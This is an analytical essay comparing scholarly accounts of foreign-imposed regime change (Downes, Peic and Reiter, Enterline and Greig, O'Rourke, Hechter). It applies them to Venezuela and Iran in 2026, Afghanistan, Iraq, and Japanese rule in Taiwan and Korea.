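The shah of Iran lasted much longer, ruling for more than twenty-five years after the 1953 coup until a revolution overthrew him in 1979. A study that stopped after ten years would count the coup as a success, which is how it looked in Washington for a long time. Downes used Iran to make this point in CNN's *Trump’s new imperialism recalls a dark period of U.S.-led regime change* (2026), saying the United States has been dealing with the consequences for almost fifty years. That is fair about Iran, although the longer the gap between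 a coup and later events, the more time other causes have had to intervene.

Violent removal is also a crude measure of failure. Patrons sometimes get what they want from a ruler who soon falls, because a treaty can outlast the person who signed it. Other rulers may survive for decades by imprisoning their opponents. Downes measures whether imposed rulers are secure, but not whether they govern well.

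### War, new institutions and the damaged state

In *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004*, Peic and Reiter argue that imposed regime change makes civil war more likely when it damages the state's infrastructural power. Infrastructural power is a state's ability to reach, tax and police its population and to carry out decisions.

War between states destroys roads and offices, and the defeated government may lose its police and tax collectors along with its army. Replacing the political institutions as well can weaken the state further, because experienced officials lose their jobs and nobody yet knows who will hold power under the new rules. A small group of rebels that a working state would have caught early can then survive and grow.

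Peic and Reiter tested the argument on civil wars that began between 1920 and 2004. They identified imposed rulers mainly from Archigos, a data set that records how national leaders gained and lost office. They treated each imposed regime change as a possible cause of civil war for five years afterward, and separated those that followed defeat in an interstate war from the rest. Their data include the civil wars that began in Afghanistan in 2003 and Iraq in 2004, but leave out very small states such as Grenada, where the American invasion of 1983 led to no civil war.

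Civil wars start in very few of the thousands of country-years in data like these, and logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of such rare events. It multiplies each of a country's characteristics by a weight, adds the results to get a score *z*, and converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Peic and Reiter used rare events logit, a version that corrects for the underestimation.

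They found that an imposed regime change almost never raises the risk of civil war unless it involves both interstate war and institutional change. Even with both, the country may stay peaceful, as West Germany and Japan did. On this view, a coup that leaves the army, the police and the ministries working should carry fairly little risk of civil war.

E-International Relations, an academic website, reports this study's estimate that regime change after an interstate war makes civil war eight times more likely. As an illustration, if a country's ordinary risk were 2 percent a year, or about 10 percent over five years, multiplying the annual risk by eight would give 16 percent a year, or about 58 percent over five years. Such a case would be much riskier than the average one in Downes's list.

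Peic and Reiter could not confirm the common assumption that occupation troops make civil war more likely. The same article on E-International Relations calls foreign soldiers one of the strongest reasons for a population to support an insurgency. Troops may provoke some people to fight and frighten others out of fighting, and these effects may partly cancel out. There may also have been too few cases to detect an effect.

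In one check, they added the years in which fifteen countries, including Poland, Norway, Greece and Ethiopia, were under foreign control around the Second World War. A civil war began in only one, Yugoslavia, in 1942. But resistance aimed purely at a foreign army is not a civil war, so this result is weak evidence of how willing people were to fight the occupier. The Greek civil war, which grew out of the wartime resistance, starts in 1945 in their data, after the Germans had left.

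Their finding about institutions is weaker than their finding about war. When they instead used a measure of imposed institutional change by the political scientists Andrew Enterline and Michael Greig, they found no statistically significant relationship with civil war. They also report that no civil war followed any regime change that installed a democracy without an interstate war. They regard this as further evidence for their argument, but it may only mean that such cases are scarce. A logistic regression cannot estimate the effect of a category in which the outcome never occurs, because the best-fitting coefficient would be infinitely negative.

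### Where the findings conflict

Downes agrees with Peic and Reiter that interveners do the most damage when they break the armed forces or the state. They disagree about what happens when an intervener replaces a ruler and leaves everything else alone. Downes considers this the most dangerous type of regime change, while Peic and Reiter expect it to hardly affect the risk of civil war.

Part of the disagreement may come from how long after a regime change each study looks for civil war. Downes uses a ten-year window, while Peic and Reiter use a five-year one. Downes and O'Rourke connect the Guatemalan coup of 1954, a covert operation without an interstate war, to a civil war that lasted 36 years and killed an estimated 200,000 people. Historians usually date the start of that war to 1960, when some army officers rebelled. That is six years after the coup, so only the ten-year window would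 include it. Data sets that require a certain number of deaths may date the war's start later.

A longer window captures slow effects like this, but it also includes more wars that had other causes. It seems reasonable that competing principals would lead to war slowly, because a ruler can put off choosing between patron and public for some years, while a scattered army is dangerous almost at once. If so, a five-year window suits military disintegration better, and Peic and Reiter would tend to miss the wars that a weak and unpopular ruler brings on.

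Downes also starts earlier, in 1816, and so includes a century of interventions that Peic and Reiter leave out. Many nineteenth-century governments had little infrastructural power to lose, and neighbours could overthrow them with small forces. Findings from that century may not apply to a modern state with a large police force.

### Venezuela after Maduro

The American seizure of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 is a useful test of the two accounts because they lead to different forecasts. The United States carried out a raid instead of fighting a war, and the Venezuelan government's institutions stayed in place, so Peic and Reiter's results imply little added risk of civil war. If the seizure counts as a leadership regime change, Downes's results put it in the most dangerous category.

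The American raid in Venezuela seems to count as regime change under Downes's definition, although he was less sure at first, telling CNN within days that it might prove to be more a decapitation than a full-scale regime change. *From Regime Change to Regime Management*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the American approach as a departure from regime change centred on democracy. President Trump said that the United States would "run" Venezuela, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio later explained that this meant running Venezuela policy.

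Before the raid, Downes and O'Rourke thought threats or air strikes were unlikely to dislodge Maduro, and they cited an estimate that an invasion would need at least 50,000 troops. They warned that Venezuela was full of armed groups, including pro-government militias and Colombian guerrillas, that could fight a new regime. They did not discuss a raid that would capture the president and leave his government in office.

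This choice has so far kept Venezuela's military from disintegrating, because soldiers and police who stayed employed had less reason to take up arms as insurgents. Installing the opposition leader, María Corina Machado, would have made disintegration more likely. Polls suggested that most Venezuelans supported her, but Downes and O'Rourke noted that about a third remained loyal to Maduro, including the people who ran the security forces.

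The competing principals problem was visible from the first day. According to The Atlantic (2026), Maduro's successor, Delcy Rodríguez, demanded his release and denounced the United States in her first public remarks after the raid, although she would need to cooperate with Washington. By October she was presenting herself as the guarantor of a democratic transition. MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026) reported that she promised elections under a "renewed" electoral authority but set no date.

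In July, Lozano (2026) wrote in *El chavismo busca truncar la transición tras el terremoto* that Rubio was working towards general elections in late 2027. Colon (2026), in *Trump's Strategy for Venezuela's Political Transition*, sets out Washington's timetable as a senior State Department official described it to reporters in October. Venezuela would renew its supreme court by mid-December 2026 and then reform its electoral council, after which Rodríguez would declare the presidency permanently vacant. RTVE's *EE.UU. busca que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia en 2027* (2026) says the United States wants that declaration in 2027. Under the constitution, it should lead to a new election, so Washington is asking Rodríguez to risk losing office.

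Rodríguez's position differs somewhat from the trap that Downes describes. The United States and most of the Venezuelan public appear to agree on elections, while Rodríguez and the ruling party have reason to delay them. The public is also divided, and Rodríguez depends on the armed minority. If she goes along with the American plan, the danger comes from her own side. RTVE reported that Machado, who had returned to Venezuela, was willing to negotiate with her, though Rodríguez dismissed the return as a "show".

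In early December Rodríguez was still acting president. The Rio Times' *Venezuela's Acting President Urges Calm* (2026) reported that she appealed for calm on both sides after a disturbance at a Mass in the city of Guanare, again without setting a date for a vote. Venezuela has gone most of a year without the civil war that some people feared, but this hardly helps to choose between the theories. Even on Downes's figures, if the risk is spread evenly at 4 percent a year, the chance of avoiding civil war in the first year would be about 96 percent. Events will be more informative if Rodríguez has to choose between holding an election she could lose and defying a patron that has already removed one president.

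### Iran after Khamenei

The apparent success in Venezuela influenced what the United States did next. The SAIS Observer's *Levers of Power* (2026) argues that it persuaded the Trump administration that removing a leader was reliable rather than risky. Iran also looked vulnerable. Its currency had collapsed, and the largest protests since 1979 had spread to more than two hundred cities before a crackdown killed thousands of people.

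On 28 February 2026, an American-Israeli strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Trump called on Iranians to take over their government. The administration soon backed away from calls for regime change, and by mid-April Trump was describing Iran's new leaders as "very reasonable" (Nephew 2026, *Let Iran Defeat Itself*).

The new leaders came from the old system. The regime quickly made Khamenei's son Mojtaba supreme leader. Vatanka (2026), in *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran’s regime*, thought the succession mattered less than the growing power of the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that protects the regime. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) described rule by a group of military, clerical and civilian figures, and said it was unclear how much power Mojtaba had.

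By December he seemed to be consolidating power (Azizi 2026, *Tehran Games*), although he had not appeared in public since the strike that injured him and communicated only in writing or through deputies. In August he chose Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards in the 1980s, to run the council responsible for national security. On 30 November Rezaei said that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until the United States accepted seven conditions, including an end to its naval blockade of Iranian ports.

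Downes and O'Rourke wrote in 2025 that the United States had never ousted a foreign leader through air power alone, partly because heads of state are hard to find and hit. In Iran the attackers did find and kill the head of state. But Downes and O'Rourke were right about the larger obstacle, which is that neither the army nor the public is likely to overthrow a government while foreigners are bombing the country.

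Whether this was an imposed regime change depends on how much of the definition a researcher applies. Two foreign governments forcibly removed Iran's effective leader and Iran remained sovereign, which fits Downes and Monten's wording, but they did not install the successor. Trump's praise in April sounded like acceptance, while the blockade that continued in December looks like rejection. It makes more sense to leave Iran out of the count and call the case a decapitation, the killing or capture of a leader whose regime carries on.

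Iran therefore provides little evidence about Downes's two mechanisms. The armed forces did not disintegrate, and Mojtaba Khamenei has no foreign patron to satisfy. If the war ends in a settlement that Iranians regard as surrender, he may have to choose between a foreign power's demands and those of his own supporters, as imposed rulers do.

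## The view that imposed regimes last where conditions and institutions favour them

West Germany, Japan and Italy became lasting democracies after foreign armies defeated their rulers. Scholars who take the conditional view accept that such successes are rare, but they think an observer could have identified the likely ones beforehand from each country's wealth, social make-up and political history, and from what the intervener tried to build there. Even Downes allows for exceptional cases with "a rare set of promising preconditions".

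An average can hide these cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that imposed regime change raises democracy scores by 8 points on a 20-point scale in favourable countries and lowers them by 1 point elsewhere. If one target in ten is favourable, the average change is −0.1. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that regime change makes no difference to democracy, and would miss the large effect in favourable countries.

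### Which countries became more democratic

In *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* (Belfer Center, 2012), Monten and Downes compared the targets of seventy imposed regime changes in the twentieth century with similar states whose rulers no foreign power had removed. Many countries became more democratic during the century without any invasion, so a simple before-and-after measure would give interveners too much credit. They report that, on average, the targets gained little democracy relative to similar states and were no more likely to become consolidated democracies. Democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones, and the United States did no better than other democracies.

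Countries became more democratic when the intervener took concrete steps to build democratic institutions, such as sponsoring elections, and the country was already economically developed and socially homogeneous, with some earlier experience of representative government. Elections in poor, divided countries achieved little. Democracy also did well when the intervener restored an earlier democratic government, as the Allies did in France, Belgium and the Netherlands. Downes and Monten give these restorations little weight because the countries had been democracies until Germany invaded them.

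Replacing only the leader was the least promising approach. A leader who owes power to foreigners often has few followers at home and little reason to risk a fair election. Augusto Pinochet, who took power in Chile in a US-backed coup in 1973, ruled as a dictator until 1990.

Some scholars blame the interveners' motives instead. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs argue that democracies prefer a friendly dictator to an unpredictable elected government. Some evidence supports this view. By one count that E-International Relations cites, 81 percent of French military interventions supported undemocratic regimes. But Peceny points out that various democracies in Downes and Monten's data did try to build democratic institutions, so bad intentions cannot explain every failure.

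The evidence for institution building is weaker than the evidence against decapitation. After matching, the link between institution building and later democracy was significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that if institution building had no effect, chance alone would produce a link at least this strong up to one time in ten. Political scientists usually require one in twenty. Interveners may also hold elections mainly where they expect them to work, in which case the elections themselves explain less of the later democracy.

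The favourable conditions are also hard to separate from one another. West Germany and Japan were both industrialized and fairly homogeneous, had held competitive elections before the war and, as Edelstein stresses, had reason to fear the Soviet Union. Panama had some favourable conditions but no shared outside threat, since its regime change came as the Cold War was ending. It was a middle-income country, and the Americans installed Endara, who had won an election in May 1989 that Noriega annulled. Panamanians have changed their presidents through elections ever since. This fits the conditional view, though Panama is only one small country.

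### How long imposed democracies survive

The political scientists Andrew Enterline and Michael Greig studied how long imposed democracies last. Vedantam (2007), in *Lessons in Forced Democracy*, described an early version of their study, which covered 41 cases over about two hundred years. Roughly a third failed within ten years. According to E-International Relations' summary of the published version, 30 percent failed in the first ten years and another 30 percent in the next forty, so 40 percent survived for half a century.

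These figures imply a risk of failure of about 3.5 percent a year in the first decade and 1.4 percent a year afterwards. Democracies may become safer as they age, but the average risk would fall even if none did, because the most fragile ones fail first and drop out of the group.

The strength of their institutions made a large difference to how long imposed democracies lasted. Enterline and Greig call a democracy weak if it holds elections but the civic institutions that support them are missing or feeble. Three quarters of the weak democracies failed within thirty years and 90 percent within sixty. Strong ones that got past their first twenty or thirty years seemed to survive indefinitely.

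Social divisions mattered too. After ten years, 90 percent of imposed democracies in culturally homogeneous countries had survived, compared with 50 percent in countries with deep ethnic divisions. For religious divisions, the figures were 84 and 60 percent. Enterline and Greig think prosperity can ease these divisions, because a richer government can offer each group more to keep its disputes within the political system.

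These cases may not all belong together. The list includes nineteenth-century Canada and New Zealand, whose settlers had pushed for self-government themselves, and former colonies in Africa and Asia. Botswana and the Gambia appear as examples of countries where early civil rights gave opponents a peaceful outlet, but soldiers overthrew the Gambia's elected government in July 1994, the year the data end.

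Imposed dictatorships have a different weakness, which is that their survival depends heavily on how long their patron is willing to protect them. The Soviet Union installed communist governments across Eastern Europe in the 1940s. They lasted about four decades, longer than most of the weak democracies, but fell within months in 1989 once the Soviet Union would no longer use force to save them.

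Enterline and Greig (2008), in *Perfect Storms*, compared the stability of ninety-four imposed governments from 1816 to 1994, including undemocratic ones. Ethnic and religious divisions were associated with unrest when the imposed institutions were democratic. So in a divided country, an imposed dictatorship may face less unrest than an imposed democracy, at least for a while. Unrest was also more common after a military defeat, in former colonies, where neighbours were hostile or had different political systems, and where the imposing state was still present. On this basis, they gave a bleak prognosis for domestic peace in Afghanistan and Iraq.

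### The Afghan Republic

In Afghanistan, the interveners tried to build institutions. After the Taliban fell in late 2001, Afghan leaders met in Bonn, Germany, and agreed on an interim government under Hamid Karzai. A new constitution in January 2004 created a powerful presidency and an elected parliament. That October, about eight million people voted in a presidential election, which Karzai won.

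Afghanistan met almost none of the other conditions. It was among the poorest countries in the world. Pashtuns, Tajiks, Hazaras and Uzbeks each had armed parties from the wars of the previous two decades. The country's only real experience of parliamentary politics was a decade under the 1964 constitution, which ended with a coup in 1973. Pakistan sheltered the Taliban's leaders.

Enterline and Greig also found that imposed democracies did better when the occupier sent a large force early, to stop insurgencies before they grew, and made clear that it would stay for years. In Afghanistan, the United States did nearly the opposite. At the end of 2002 it had fewer than 10,000 troops there, and a separate international force of about 5,000 stayed in and around Kabul. American troop numbers did not reach about 100,000 until 2010, by which time the Taliban had recovered. In December 2009, President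 Obama announced the last big reinforcement and said in the same speech that troops would start coming home in July 2011.

Afghanistan's presidential elections got worse over time. In 2009 investigators threw out about a million of Karzai's votes for fraud, and his rival, Abdullah Abdullah, withdrew from the run-off. In 2014 the American secretary of state, John Kerry, had to broker a power-sharing deal between Abdullah and Ashraf Ghani. The 2019 election produced fewer than two million valid votes from more than nine million registered voters, and in March 2020 Ghani and Abdullah held rival inaugurations. Ghani fled on 15 August 2021 as the Taliban reached the capital.

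The Republic lasted seventeen and a half years under its constitution. Half of ethnically divided cases fail within ten years, and the average failed democracy in Enterline and Greig's study lasted about thirteen, so the Republic outlasted both marks. Three quarters of weak democracies fail within thirty years, and the Republic fell well before that point.

So the survival figures were a reasonable guide to Afghanistan. The forecast of unrest was less impressive, since both countries were already at war in 2008. The Republic's age is also a doubtful measure of how strong its institutions were. Foreign grants paid for about three quarters of public spending in its last years, and its army relied on American aircraft and contractors, so its survival depended partly on how long the United States was willing to support it. The Republic might well have fallen in under ten years if the United States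 had left in 2011, and it might still exist if the Americans had stayed.

### Iraq

Iraq's prospects looked at least as poor, because it had ethnic and religious divisions and a long history of dictatorship. *Can Iraq democratize* forecast its future from a base rate. Since the end of the nineteenth century, thirty countries had lived under autocracies as extreme and long-lasting as Iraq's. Nine of them later became coherent democracies, and only two of those were established democracies.

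Enterline and Greig were right to expect violence in Iraq, but its political system has survived. In November 2025 Iraqis elected a parliament for the sixth time under the 2005 constitution. Oil is a likely reason for the system's survival, because it lets the Iraqi state pay its own soldiers and officials, which the Afghan Republic never could. This fits the idea that money helps to hold a divided country together. The return of American forces in 2014 also helped.

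But an imposed regime can survive without making a country much more democratic. Downes and Monten noted in 2012 that Iraq was barely more democratic than before the invasion, on measures such as Freedom House's yearly ratings. They put the toll at about 4,500 American military deaths and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilian deaths, and the financial cost at over 4.5 trillion dollars, including interest and veterans' care. Iraq could count as a success so far because its government has survived, but it would be hard to call it one based on gains in democracy.

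### Peace between former enemies

Many interveners care more about their own safety than about democracy, and the evidence on safety is more encouraging, at least after a war. In *Ensuring Peace*, Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008) examined every period of peace that followed a cease-fire between states from 1914 to 2001. Peace lasted longer when the war had ended in an imposed regime change. This effect faded over time if the victor had installed a puppet, but not if it had installed a democracy. The strength of the cease-fire agreement made almost no difference.

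A defeated government can sign an agreement, rearm and fight again, as Germany did after 1918. A victor that replaces the government has less need to trust its promises. Saddam Hussein stayed in power after losing the Gulf War of 1991, and the United States fought him again in 2003. The two states have not gone to war since his fall, though Iraq has had other problems. E-International Relations' *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* adds that imposing a regime has kept the peace more reliably than sending peacekeepers.

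A sceptic could reply that victors can usually impose a regime only after a crushing victory, and that a crushed country cannot fight for some time, whoever governs it. Lo and colleagues tested whether shifts in the balance of power affected the length of the peace, but I doubt any such measure fully reflects Germany's condition in 1945, when it had no army and four foreign powers occupied it.

Downes and O'Rourke (2016) were much more pessimistic. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, they found that most regime changes, open and covert, either failed to reduce the chance of a militarized dispute between intervener and target or increased it. A militarized dispute is a threat, display or use of force between states, and most stop far short of war. They attribute this result to the competing principals problem, with Kabila's break with Rwanda as the main example.

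A democratic successor might not solve this problem, because the public may want the policies the intervener objects to. Good Authority's *The Trump administration wants regime change in Iran* cites a poll, taken years before the 2026 war, in which 81 percent of Iranians called developing the country's nuclear programme "very important".

### Covert operations

Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) compares 64 covert American attempts from 1947 to 1989 with overt ones. The covert attempts brought an American-backed government to power in 25 cases, or 39 percent, compared with about two thirds of the overt attempts, of which there were only six. Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021) review the results in detail in *Roundtable 13-3*.

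The governments that mattered most to the United States were the hardest to topple. O'Rourke classes operations as offensive if they aimed to overthrow a current adversary, usually a communist government. The first eighteen offensive operations failed. She counts only Afghanistan in the 1980s as a success, although its communist government held on until 1992, three years after Soviet troops left. About half of the non-offensive operations succeeded. The United States did best against weak states that were democracies and its allies.

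Successful operations brought the United States little benefit over the next decade. The governments it installed were no less likely to get into a militarized dispute with it than countries it had left alone, and they did not vote with it more often at the United Nations or trade with it more. When an attempt failed, the surviving government became more hostile on all these measures. Secrecy gave little protection, since most of the operations became known, as War on the Rocks (2019) reports.

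O'Rourke argues that American governments kept trying because secrecy moderately lowers the chance of success but greatly reduces the burden of an attempt, so leaders decide they might as well try. Grauer finds this hard to reconcile with her view that they calculated rationally. The United States began fifteen offensive operations in 1949 and 1950, and thirteen of them had failed by 1956. It then started three more, again by supporting dissidents, and those also failed.

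### Why the studies of peace disagree

The three studies differ in both their cases and their outcomes.

| Study | Cases | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and colleagues | Cease-fires between states, 1914–2001 | Length of the peace | Longer after imposed regime change |
| Downes and O'Rourke | Completed regime changes, open and covert | Militarized disputes between intervener and target | Mostly no fewer, sometimes more |
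| O'Rourke | 70 American attempts, 1947–89, including failures | Fall of the target; later disputes, UN votes and trade | Covert attempts mostly failed; relations no better after success and worse after failure |

Lo and colleagues compare countries that have just fought a war, which are unusually likely to fight again. The United States and Guatemala were unlikely to go to war with or without the coup of 1954. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recent enemies have a 30 percent chance of another war within twenty years, and that a superpower and a small neighbour have a 1 percent chance. Halving both risks would prevent fifteen wars among a hundred pairs of recent enemies, but only one among two hundred pairs of a superpower and a small neighbour. No data set of this size could detect the second effect.

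The studies also measure different outcomes. A new government may never fight its patron but still quarrel with it over borders, bases or rebels, which one study would count as lasting peace and the other as a series of disputes. The findings also overlap more than the papers' titles suggest. Lo and colleagues find that the effect fades for puppets, which is roughly what Downes and O'Rourke would predict, since a puppet either turns against its patron or loses power to somebody who will. It is reasonable to conclude that replacing an enemy's government after a major war can prevent another war, particularly if the new government is a democracy, but the findings offer little support for a coup against a government that was never going to attack.

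### Can an intervener create the right conditions?

An intervener can do some of the things that seem to help, such as sending enough troops at the start, committing itself to staying, and building institutions instead of only changing the ruler. But Enterline and Greig also found more unrest where the imposing state was present, so sending more troops is not a simple remedy. A large force may help early and provoke people later, or occupiers may stay longest where there is already trouble.

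An intervener has little control over the other conditions. American aid in West Germany and Japan helped to revive economies that already had factories, engineers and skilled workers. Afghan incomes rose quickly during the first decade of the Republic, but the state never came close to funding itself. A country cannot acquire a history of representative government in a few years, and an intervener could make a divided society homogeneous only by partition or expulsion. An intervener may be able to keep hostile neighbours from interfering, though the United States never stopped Pakistan from doing so in Afghanistan.

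Intervening governments therefore get favourable conditions mainly by choosing countries that already have them, and they seldom get to choose freely. Weak and poor states are the easiest to overthrow but the least likely to become democratic afterwards, which Downes and Monten call the paradox of imposed regime change. United Nations missions have a better record of leaving democracies behind, but this is partly because they often arrive when the warring parties are ready for peace.

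Venezuela has better prospects for democracy than Afghanistan or Iraq had. It elected its governments competitively for four decades after 1958, it was once among the richest countries in Latin America, and its politics do not divide along ethnic or religious lines. But its economy has shrunk enormously since 2013, and the United States has so far removed only the president, which is the approach least likely to produce democracy. If the promised reform of the electoral council leads to a fair vote, then on the conditional view Venezuelan democracy has a better chance than the average for imposed regime changes would suggest.

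## The view that people accept foreign rule when it governs well and fairly

An intervener can do little about a country's wealth or history, but it can choose how to govern. The sociologist Michael Hechter argues in *Alien Rule* (2013) that rulers are at a disadvantage when they are foreign, but that people will still accept them if they supply what people need and treat them fairly.

In the book chapter *Alien Rule and Its Discontents* (2013), Hechter defines alien rule as the government of one cultural group by members of another. The definition covers colonies, occupied countries and discontented nations inside larger states, but also companies, university departments and families with an outsider in charge. Such a broad definition makes it easy to find people who live contentedly under outsiders, but an occupied population can't simply leave, as a professor who dislikes an outside head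 of department can. In another chapter, *Dynamics of Military Occupation*, Hechter himself calls military occupation the most extreme form of alien rule, so the milder cases are weak evidence about it.

Hechter (2015), in *Legitimating Alien Rule*, argues that foreign rulers can become legitimate, meaning that people believe they have a right to be obeyed, if their government is effective and fair. Government is effective when people have access to a growing economy and plenty of "culturally appropriate collective goods", which are things that benefit a whole community, such as public order, courts and roads, and that suit its culture. People may feel little gratitude, for example, for a school that teaches only in the ruler's language. Government is fair when rulers follow the rules of procedural justice, such as hearing both sides of a dispute and applying the same law to everyone, even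 if people dislike the result.

### Why a foreign ruler would govern well

Outsiders sometimes make fairer rulers than locals because they have no relatives or faction to favour. Genoa's leading families kept fighting one another, so in 1194 the city began hiring an outsider, called a podestà, to govern for a year at a time. He brought his own soldiers and judges and could not marry or trade in the city. When his term ended, he had to stay while auditors examined his conduct, and they could fine him.

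The podestà had a reason to be fair because Genoa employed him, but a conqueror has no employer and will govern well only if it serves some purpose of his own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working court system costs 100 million dollars to set up and increases tax revenue by 20 million a year. It pays for itself after five years, so a ruler who expects to stay for thirty years has good reason to build it. An occupier who expects to leave after three would lose 40 million by building it.

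Hechter concedes in the book's conclusion that this reason is often missing. European states took colonies largely for markets, labour and raw materials, and occupiers usually pursue their own strategic and economic interests. Occupiers who don't plan to stay need only enough order to exploit the territory. He expects such rulers to meet nationalist resistance sooner or later.

Edelstein thinks people will tolerate an occupier only if they believe it will leave, but an occupier that is about to leave has less reason to govern well. The United States partly avoided this problem in West Germany and Japan because it wanted both countries as allies for decades after the occupations ended.

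Planning to stay does not guarantee good government either. Hechter (2021), in *Internal Colonialism, Alien Rule, and Famine in Ireland and Ukraine*, compares the Irish famine of the 1840s with the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s and looks at what the two countries had in common, including rule by outsiders. Popular explanations blame free-market doctrine in London for the first famine and Stalin's resentment of Ukrainian resistance for the second. Neither Britain nor the Soviet Union intended to leave. But to govern well, a ruler must also need the population's goodwill, or at least its prosperity, and both governments evidently thought they could do without either.

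### Taiwan and Korea under Japan

Japan took Taiwan from China in 1895, annexed Korea in 1910, and ruled both until 1945. In *Resistance to alien rule in Taiwan and Korea* (2009), Hechter, Matesan and Hale ask why nationalists resisted more in Korea than in Taiwan. They argue that resistance requires both people willing to take part and a demand for self-rule. More people are willing to take part when the ruler strips local elites of their authority and gives them little reason to collaborate, while fair and effective government reduces the demand for self-rule. In their comparison, resistance was greatest in the early years of foreign rule, and weaker where elites had better opportunities and where government was fairer.

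The contrast was clearest after the First World War. On 1 March 1919 Koreans began nationwide protests for independence. The colonial police, who had reason to play down the protests, counted 1,214 of them and about 1.1 million participants before troops and police crushed the movement. Activists in Taiwan asked for much less. From 1921 to 1934 they repeatedly petitioned Japan for a local parliament, often ending with a declaration of loyalty. Lai (2025) reports in *Norm contestation and framing strategies* that the petitioners were mostly landowners and young intellectuals who lived fairly comfortably under Japanese rule.

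Japan governed both Taiwan and Korea unfairly, but it governed Korea more harshly. All of Korea's governors-general had military backgrounds, while civilians governed Taiwan from 1919 to 1936. Still, Japan never treated the Taiwanese as equals. Its parliament never debated their petitions, and the police arrested many of the activists.

The ranking also depends on the measure of resistance. By Japanese counts, colonial forces killed about 12,000 Taiwanese rebels between 1898 and 1902, and about 17,000 Korean guerrillas between 1907 and 1910. Taiwan had about 3 million people and Korea at least 13 million, so the death rate was roughly three times as high in Taiwan. Deaths are a poor measure of resistance because they also reflect how brutally an army fights, but they suggest that Koreans resisted more than the Taiwanese mainly in the later years.

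Deciding which revolts were nationalist is also difficult. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, members of a temple in the Taiwanese city of Tainan launched the largest uprising against the colonial state in 1915. They objected to Japanese control of the sugar and forestry industries, but they also held the millenarian belief that the world would be completely transformed.

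Several other explanations fit the same facts. Korea had been an independent kingdom for centuries, so Koreans had a state to restore, while Taiwan had been an outlying part of the Chinese empire. Lai accepts that this history mattered but thinks it cannot explain how activists in each colony chose their arguments. Koreans appealed to US President Woodrow Wilson and other foreign leaders, whereas the Taiwanese appealed to Japan's constitution.

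Harsh or unfair rule may be a result of resistance as well as a cause of it. Cumings (2021), in *Korea, A Unique Colony*, attributes Japan's heavy-handed policy mainly to the sharp resistance it met between 1905 and 1910. Resistance can't fully explain the policy, though, since the Taiwanese also fought hard at first and later got somewhat milder treatment.

Better policing, rather than fair rule, could explain the calm in Taiwan. Taiwan Today describes how the colonial government surveyed the land, mapped the villages and listed who was entitled to live in each one, after which rebels had nowhere to hide. Taiwan is also an island, so rebels could not easily flee abroad, whereas Korean guerrillas could escape into Manchuria.

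After the 1919 protests, Japan relaxed its rule in Korea and allowed some Korean newspapers, and no later protest was as large. But Japan also expanded the police, so the relaxed rule may not explain why later protests were smaller. Two colonies are too few to show whether fairness, prior statehood or surveillance made the difference.

Taiwan's experience after Japanese rule is better evidence for Hechter. China's Nationalist government took over in 1945, and crowds welcomed its troops. Most Taiwanese were ethnically Chinese, so the new rulers were less foreign than the Japanese. But the Nationalists were corrupt, and prices soared. In February 1947 the Taiwanese rebelled, and government troops killed between 18,000 and 28,000 people, by a later official estimate. A shared culture was not enough to make people accept a government that ruled badly. Many Taiwanese also came to regard the mainlanders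 as outsiders, which suggests that whether rulers seem foreign depends partly on how they behave.

Lai cites similar evidence from the French empire. The political scientist Adria Lawrence found that colonial subjects there demanded independence mainly after France had refused them political equality. French Guiana, where France granted equality, had no strong independence movement. Moroccan activists asked for reforms in 1934, got almost none, and demanded independence ten years later.

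### How Afghans judged foreign troops and the Taliban

Nationalists believe that people want to govern themselves and will resent foreign rulers, even those who govern well. If so, people should judge the same conduct differently depending on who is responsible. Lyall, Imai and Blair (2011), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, tested this in Afghanistan. They expected Pashtuns, the ethnic group most Taliban came from, to excuse harm by the Taliban as forced by the war, but to see harm by foreign troops as proof of the troops' bad character.

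In January and February 2011, an Afghan survey firm interviewed 2,754 men in 204 villages across five majority-Pashtun provinces. Asking directly about the Taliban would have been dangerous, and on average three other people were present at each interview. Lyall and colleagues therefore used an endorsement experiment. Interviewers described four proposals, including prison reform and direct elections to district councils, and asked how strongly each man agreed with them. A third of the men, chosen at random, heard that the Taliban had made the proposals, a third heard that foreign forces had made them, and the rest heard no name. Both sides had endorsed all four. If men who heard the Taliban's name agreed with a proposal more strongly than men who heard no name, the difference indicated support for the Taliban.

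The interviewers also asked each man whether he or his family had been injured or had property damaged in the past year. About 37 percent blamed foreign forces for such harm, and 33 percent blamed the Taliban.

Men who reported harm by foreign forces supported them less and supported the Taliban more. Men who reported harm by the Taliban supported the Taliban slightly less, but did not support the foreign forces more. Lyall and colleagues measured support by how much an endorsement changed a man's opinion of the reforms. The Taliban gained more support from harm by foreign forces than the foreign forces gained from harm by the Taliban. The difference was 0.42 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions varied), with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.81, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

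These men also thought foreign forces took far less care than the Taliban to protect civilians. Asked how often each side took precautions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 3 (always), they gave foreign forces an average of 0.56 and the Taliban 1.92, though the Taliban had killed an estimated 2,080 Afghan civilians in 2010 and foreign forces 440.

This is good evidence of bias, but it also weakens the main result. The men decided for themselves who had harmed them, and some may have blamed foreign troops for Taliban bombs. Men who already favoured the Taliban would be more likely to do that, so their attitudes would affect the harm they reported. Foreign troops may also have raided Taliban supporters more often. When Lyall and colleagues used military records of violence near each village instead of the men's reports, they found no consistent link between violence and attitudes.

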